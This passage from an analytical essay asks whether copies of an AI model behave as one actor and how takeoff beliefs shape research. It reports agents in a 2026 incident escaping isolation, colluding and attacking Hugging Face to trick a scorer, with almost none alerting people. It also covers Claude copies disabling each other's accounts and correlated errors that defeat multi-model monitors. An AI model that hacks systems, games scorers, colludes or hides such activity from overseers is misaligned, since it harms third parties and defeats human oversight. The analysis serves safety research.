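Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one letter and added copies that always used the other. With enough of these committed copies, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. At the lowest share, one committed copy was enough to switch a group of 48. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started with the less favored letter switched without any committed copies. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

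Critics objected that nobody can distinguish such results from data leakage, in which models reproduce material about similar experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this objection but accepts that more work is needed. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use these groups as stand-ins for human societies, but it matters less for step 3, because the group's choice was hard to predict from single copies whatever caused it.

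A more serious limitation for step 3 is that nothing in the experiment depended on the letter. Copies of a dominant AI could develop arbitrary habits like these and still agree on everything that mattered to people.

### When cooperation has a cost

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of one model play a 20-round game that gave each copy a reason not to cooperate. Each copy received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points, and if nobody contributed, each kept 10. But if one copy kept its points while the other three contributed all of theirs, it ended with 22 and the others with 12 each.

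A copy that was certain the others would choose exactly as it did should contribute everything, even if it cared only about its own score, because it would get 16 points instead of the 10 it would get if they all contributed nothing. In half of the games, Long and Teplica told the copies that they were playing against themselves, and in the other half only that they were playing against other AI agents. They also told some groups to value the common good and others to maximize their own points.

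The results differed from model to model. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to value the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing against themselves, as did copies of Qwen3 told to be selfish. But copies of Llama 4 told to be selfish contributed less when they knew, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. When copies of Llama 4 received only the rules of the game, their contributions fell toward zero whether or not they knew.

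More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less than others in games like this one. A longer record of past rounds can also reduce cooperation. In one test in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time with a record of one earlier round, but only 25 percent of the time with a record of 80. Several other models almost always cooperated, regardless of the record's length. Copies of a model like GPT-OSS-20B might therefore treat each other differently if they had been running for different lengths of time, even with identical weights.

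Thinking alike can also make coordination harder, just as two identical people meeting in a narrow corridor might keep stepping to the same side. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents guessed numbers and received feedback only on the group's result. Copies of Qwen3 sometimes jumped back and forth between two neighboring numbers. They often identified the pattern but didn't attribute it to the other agents' unseen guesses. Other models coordinated better, so copies don't always have this problem.

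Copies can also end up in open conflict. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers watched three copies of the same Claude model work on one program for four hours. Each copy had to translate the program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed, according to a description quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that the copies took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began disabling each other's accounts. They shared the same weights and whatever general goals training had given them, but their incompatible tasks were enough to cause conflict.

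### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, copies of an OpenAI model cooperated on a much larger scale and without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other, but some found a way to leave messages for the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

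About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. Many agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They were looking at Hugging Face for information about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them.

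The agents can look either united or divided, depending on which ones are counted. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, 42 percent did not, but the 1,200 weren't all active at the same time. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined. The 700 were also at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI had launched, but most of the others apparently never used the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

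There is further evidence that the agents acted as a unit. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. METR didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Agents also understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

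But the group also had leaders, rules and disputes. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Agents adopted rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing each other's plans, but the rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some overwrote each other's work, and after one accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages. Recruiters pressured agents that hesitated to sacrifice their own tasks. At least one agent concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

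Habits spread through the group much as letters did in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but it went unused. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time others copied it. The attack spread even faster, with the share of agents taking part rising from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours of one agent confirming that it had found a way in.

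The agents also shared a mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the answers the scorer counted as correct. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Having many copies didn't help them find the error, perhaps because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same research paper.

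Someone who treated these agents as a single attacker would have predicted fairly well what most of them would do once the attack began. But they couldn't have predicted when it would start or what it would target, because that depended on what individual agents discovered and who read their messages. They would also have underestimated the danger if they had tested only one copy. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, even with much more time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes that the agents became more capable by using each other's discoveries.

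The incident doesn't show that identical weights caused the cooperation. One OpenAI researcher pointed out to METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents' interests also matched, since a way to trick the scorer would have helped all of them. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, one copy could succeed only if the others failed. Cooperation may therefore depend more on whether the agents' tasks conflict than on whether they share weights. But the two cases also differed in models and group sizes, and the agents in Anthropic's test started out unaware of each other.

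OpenAI restricted the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and METR concentrated on the last week. Most of the records were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze them. The researchers warn that its analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated.

### Similar mistakes across companies

Models from several companies can behave like a single actor. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had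 highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

The similarity could defeat safeguards that depend on using several suppliers. Suppose five companies' models monitor a network, and each misses a certain kind of attack 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 attacks. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss it about 5 percent of the time, or 5,000 times as often.

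The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent actors. This gives some support to the view that the world will behave as if there were a single AI, even if no company wins. But it is also a reason to model many systems together, because a shared flaw could make them all fail at once even if none has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

Models that make the same factual mistakes on a test also don't necessarily share goals or respond to other agents in the same way. The models that Ashery and colleagues tested favored different letters, and those in *The Memory Curse* differed greatly in how long they kept cooperating.

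### How a superintelligence might differ

A defender of the irrelevance argument can reply that existing models are poor at something a superintelligence would do well. Copies of a superintelligence might have no conflict of interest, depending on what kind of goal they share. If every copy wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, none of them cares which copy makes the paperclips. If every copy wants to finish its own task or get a high score for itself, their goals can conflict, as the tasks did in Anthropic's test, even though the goals are worded identically.

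A superintelligence could also have means of control that human organizations lack. A government can't read its officials' minds or replace a disloyal general with an exact copy of a loyal one. An AI with access to its own weights and records might be able to inspect its copies, retrain any whose aims had drifted and delete those it couldn't correct. It could reset copies regularly so that none had enough separate experience to develop different aims.

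A dominant AI might not need perfect loyalty from its copies. If it ran a million copies and one in 10,000 turned against the rest, there would be 100 rebels. Among the groups that needed a committed minority to change their convention, the lowest threshold that Ashery and colleagues found was 2 percent, which would be 20,000 copies. We can't infer the threshold for a rebellion from an experiment with letters, but a dominant AI that watched its copies would presumably raise it.

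These are good reasons to doubt that internal conflict would bring down a superintelligence after it had won, but they don't show that it would start out united. To keep its copies loyal, it would have to ensure that they pursued the same goals in new situations and after learning different things. Developers haven't solved this problem for today's models, and an AI only somewhat better than people at AI research might not have solved it either.

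Experiments on today's models can show that shared weights aren't sufficient for cooperation and that copies can organize themselves without anyone telling them to, but not which of these tendencies will become stronger as models improve. The evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning made models less cooperative in simple games, while the much more capable agents in the Hugging Face incident made sacrifices for each other. Most of the games also used models that are now at least one generation old, and only points were at stake.

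Disloyal copies would matter most before an AI had won, when a single copy might stop it by warning people. If 1,000 copies knew about a planned takeover and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent. But copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, so they might all stay silent. When METR searched about 1,300 records from the Hugging Face incident, it found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none that had tried.

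## Surveys and published statements: takeoff beliefs and research methods

If the irrelevance argument influences people, those who expect a fast takeoff with one winner should be less interested in complexity methods, the tools of system-level modeling. They could still use these methods to study how the winning AI's copies behave together, or what its rivals do before it wins. A survey could test for this difference by asking the same people about their takeoff beliefs and their interest in complexity methods. None of the main surveys of AI researchers appears to have done so, although a smaller one may have. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from surveys that asked about one topic or the other and from what researchers have written about their choice of work.

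### How many researchers expect an explosion

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In several rounds, it described an argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The argument is that AI would do nearly all research, and the resulting feedback would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

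About half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the intelligence explosion argument roughly even odds or better of being correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12 percent thought the argument quite likely to be correct and 26 percent quite unlikely. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the share giving it roughly even odds or better had risen only to 54 percent by 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports 53 percent for 2023.

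The same respondents didn't necessarily expect a fast takeoff. In 2016 the median answers were a 20 percent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. None of these questions was about a single winner, and several companies could go through an intelligence explosion at the same time.

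In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. In the same poll, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 38 percent named malicious use as the main risk, 28 percent named structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions, and a smaller share named AI with the wrong goals.

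Totals like these can't show whether people who hold one belief also tend to hold the other. If 48 of 100 researchers expect self-improving AI within two years and 28 think structural effects are the main risk, the number who believe both could be anywhere from 0 to 28.

### Which catastrophes they consider likely

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closer to the question by surveying AI safety and governance researchers. They wrote to 135, and 75 answered. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. One was a quick takeover by a single hostile AI, two came from Christiano's essay on gradual and sudden failure, and the rest were war, deliberate misuse and "other".

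The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". On average, the researchers gave the single hostile AI less than a fifth of the total probability. Since starting in the field, 69 percent had lowered their estimate for it, but this may be because they learned of other scenarios rather than because they stopped expecting a fast takeoff. The survey also predates today's language models, so it is better evidence about the field's history than about what researchers believe now.

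Researchers didn't write about scenarios in proportion to these probabilities. "Other" had the highest median, but most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up. So a researcher who thinks a single winner is unlikely may still spend most of their reading time on that scenario. When a reader objected that the results gave no guidance on what to do, a reply on behalf of Clarke and colleagues said the survey was meant to find out what people thought would go wrong, not which remedies they favored.

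AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It again covers people who publish at leading venues, most of whom don't specialize in safety. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 83 percent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern for the next 30 years, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The researchers who ran the survey think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

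These answers suggest that worry about society-wide harm is common, but worry doesn't imply a research method or even a priority. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. It points out that people can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about something else.

People may not treat a single winner and competition among many actors as alternatives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics and the centralization of power were both among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five years. But the ranking combines all the experts' answers, so different experts could have been worried about each risk.

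### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, thought others overstated the risk of catastrophe, and wanted AGI sooner. People in the other prioritized safety and thought advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself.

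Both views are mainly about what a single AI will be like. None of the nine statements is about competition, markets or groups of AIs, so Critch could agree that each company's AI is a tool and still expect the companies together to ruin the world. The survey would have classified him by a question that matters little to his argument. The omission may reflect how most experts think about the subject, or only Field's choice of objections, which he took from earlier interviews where people responded to standard arguments for existential risk.

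An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, did record respondents' type of work alongside their estimates of risk. But respondents could only say whether they had done a lot of technical safety research or a lot of governance and strategy research, and someone who simulates a population of AI agents might choose either option.

### What takeoff speed does to a researcher's job

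In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people's beliefs about takeoff should change their work. In a fast takeoff, he argues, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today. Most companies then have little reason to work on it, so people who already worry about extinction must do most of the research themselves, and their task is to solve a technical problem.

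In a slow takeoff, less capable AIs cause similar problems before more capable ones do, and companies work on those problems because they want their products to behave well. Someone worried about extinction should then look for the problems that companies will neglect. Shlegeris says this requires predicting "what things will be obvious to whom when".

Suppose AI safety consists of ten problems, and companies would solve one of them without outside help in a fast takeoff and eight in a slow one. A researcher who picks a problem at random has a 90 percent chance of choosing one that would otherwise go unsolved if takeoff is fast, and a 20 percent chance if it is slow. Predicting which problems companies will neglect would therefore make the researcher's work five times as useful in the slow takeoff, but only about 1.1 times as useful in the fast one.

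This supports the idea that people who expect a fast takeoff will be less interested in how other actors behave. But the predictions Shlegeris has in mind are informal, and a researcher could make them by talking to engineers at AI companies, without building any model.

He also kept picturing a fast takeoff after he had mostly accepted that it would be slow, which led him to misunderstand colleagues. For example, he thought Christiano's method of training AI with the help of earlier AIs was a proposal that companies would never have thought of otherwise. He later came to see it as a forecast of what they would do anyway, pushed to its limits. If such gaps between belief and habit are common, a survey that asks people what takeoff they expect might miss the assumption that guides their work.

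In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram linking disputed hypotheses about AI, such as that progress will be discontinuous, to the research agendas that depend on them. The diagram shows what people should work on if they act consistently on their beliefs, but not how many people do so.

In 2020, the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI: a superintelligence, an ecology of many different systems, and a general-purpose technology like electricity. He didn't think people had to choose one, because someone who worries mainly about superintelligence may still need to understand the economy and politics from which it would emerge. This is close to saying that B, the value of modeling the period before a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), isn't zero.

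Groups that study many actors tend to justify their approach by the kind of problem they see. Critch and David Krueger's 2020 research agenda sorts problems by how many people or institutions give instructions and how many AIs carry them out. Making one AI serve one person well doesn't settle what happens when many AIs serve many people with conflicting aims. Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague likewise studies systems in which many people and AIs interact. Neither reason depends on a slow takeoff. But a research group has an incentive to present its methods as necessary for the problem, even if its founders chose them because they already knew how to use them.

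### Fast takeoffs and many actors

If takeoff beliefs decided people's methods, two cells of this table would be empty:

| | Mostly studies what a single AI will do | Studies how many actors interact |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast or concentrated takeoff | Yudkowsky, Soares | Bostrom, Kokotajlo |
| Expects a slower or more widely shared takeoff | Christiano, Ngo | Hanson, Kulveit and colleagues |

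Two cells of the table fit the stereotype. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sudden takeover and concentrate on why an AI's goals would be fatal, although they also propose a treaty among many countries. Hanson doubts that one project can pull far ahead, and uses ordinary economics to study future societies of machines. Kulveit and colleagues are in the bottom row because they describe a gradual process, although they don't rule out a faster one.

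The other two cells hold the exceptions. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, and he co-wrote the mathematical model of teams racing to build AI. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario follows an American company and its Chinese rival month by month. The group still expects a fast takeoff. In the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all.

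Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also considers how rapid AI progress would distribute power among many actors. If AI improves only its own software, power is likely to be concentrated among owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. If AI also improves chip technology, countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, would share that power. If it automates the whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part. Even someone certain of an explosion would have to study supply chains to predict who would benefit.

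Christiano is the best-known exception in the other direction. He expects a slow takeoff and has described a failure involving a society of AIs, but his technical work is about training an individual AI that people can trust. Ngo is another exception. He took AI services seriously but advised technical researchers to focus on unified agents.

Critch doesn't fit either row because he thinks his argument holds at any takeoff speed. Tadepalli doesn't fit either row because his simulations produce a software explosion about half the time. He attributes 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs to one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Better data on that rate could move him to either row without changing his methods.

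These examples show that people who expect a fast takeoff can still be interested in interactions, but they don't rule out a tendency for such people to be less interested. If 5 of 50 researchers who expect a fast takeoff studied interactions, compared with 25 of 50 who expect a slow one, there would be a large difference between the groups and still five examples like these. The named people are also famous, and may be unusual in combining several kinds of work. Most of them don't use complexity methods in the strict sense. *AI 2027* is a detailed story supported by forecasts, and Bostrom's race model is a short piece of game theory. Someone who accepts that rivals matter can still think a careful essay is a better way to study them than a simulation.

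### Whether a slow takeoff favors early work on institutions

A slow takeoff can make today's work on laws and institutions less valuable, although many people assume it makes such work more valuable by leaving more time to prepare. During a slow takeoff, AI would transform the world before it became able to take over. Mass unemployment could bring down governments, and the companies that matter could be ones that don't exist yet. A law written for today's laboratories might then be useless by the time AI could take over.

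For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that events make an institution obsolete. The institution has an 80 percent chance of still being useful if the critical moment comes after one year, but only an 11 percent chance if it comes after ten. On these assumptions, someone who expects a fast takeoff has more reason to build institutions now, provided there is time to build them.

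*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends an early start for a related reason. It argues that decisions will come too quickly for people to study the issues first, so they should begin designing institutions for new problems, including the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. The irrelevance argument would lead one to expect the opposite recommendation from people who think progress will be explosive.

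Institutions can also adapt. Six European countries created a common authority for coal and steel in the early 1950s, and it developed into the European Union, which now regulates AI. An institution that can change its own rules may survive a slow takeoff better than a detailed law.

The same distinction applies to models. A model that includes the actual contracts between today's AI companies and their customers could be out of date within a year. But some findings would still hold for companies not yet founded, such as the finding that a ring of companies fails if each depends on both neighbors, but not if each can survive losing one. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the case for detailed models of the present more than the case for learning how such systems behave.

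### Training, money and doubts about the tools

Even if a survey found that people who expect a fast takeoff use complexity methods less, the belief might not be the cause. People's training could influence both what they expect and which methods they use. Suppose a survey covers 100 computer scientists and 100 social scientists, and 60 of the computer scientists but only 20 of the social scientists expect a fast takeoff. Suppose also that 10% of the computer scientists and 50% of the social scientists use complexity methods, whatever takeoff they expect. Then 20% of the people who expect a fast takeoff would use complexity methods, compared with about 37% of the others, even though the belief had no effect on which methods they used.

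Within each profession, people who expect a fast takeoff are as likely to use complexity methods as people who don't. With the professions combined, 16 of the 80 people who expect a fast takeoff use these methods (20 percent), compared with 44 of the other 120 (37 percent), so it would look as if the belief discouraged people from using them.

Some evidence suggests that training matters this much. In Field's survey, 70 percent of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Safety researchers knew such ideas better but knew less about some technical parts of machine learning. People seem to learn what their own community discusses, which may not include complexity methods. But interest in an intelligence explosion isn't confined to one profession. Chan and colleagues include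 the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves as well as many computer scientists.

Financial incentives could have a similar effect. A company that sells AI has a reason to pay for research that makes its own model reliable. It has less reason to pay for a model of how its whole industry behaves, because its competitors would benefit as much and the results might support stricter regulation. These incentives are changing now that companies run many agents at once. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the patchwork hypothesis, and Anthropic tested what copies of its own model do to each other. Neither company needed to change its view of takeoff to become interested in how agents interact.

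Researchers can also have good reasons to distrust the methods. In the earlier simulation of five laboratories, testing kept declining because the fastest laboratory cut its testing whenever a rival came close. If the fastest laboratory always tests for six weeks and everything else stays the same, average testing time falls to about six weeks and stays there. Nobody knows which rule real companies follow, and a modeler who wants a particular conclusion can often find a plausible rule that produces it. A researcher might avoid such models for this reason regardless of how many winners they expect.

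Research methods could also influence beliefs about takeoff. Someone who spends years modeling markets of AI agents may find a world with many AIs easier to imagine, and therefore think it more likely.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Field randomly assigned participants different readings, one of them from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, to see whether their opinions about safety changed. Researchers could randomly assign people arguments for either a fast or a slow takeoff, then ask which of several research proposals they would fund. If beliefs about takeoff drive which methods people choose, those who read the case for a fast takeoff should give less to system-level modeling than those who read the case for a slow one.

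Such a study would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 20 and 37 percent. Field's survey had 111 people in total, about ten of them safety researchers. AI Impacts has surveyed well over a thousand researchers in each recent round except 2022, so adding two questions to its next survey would be enough to show whether the link exists among AI researchers in general.
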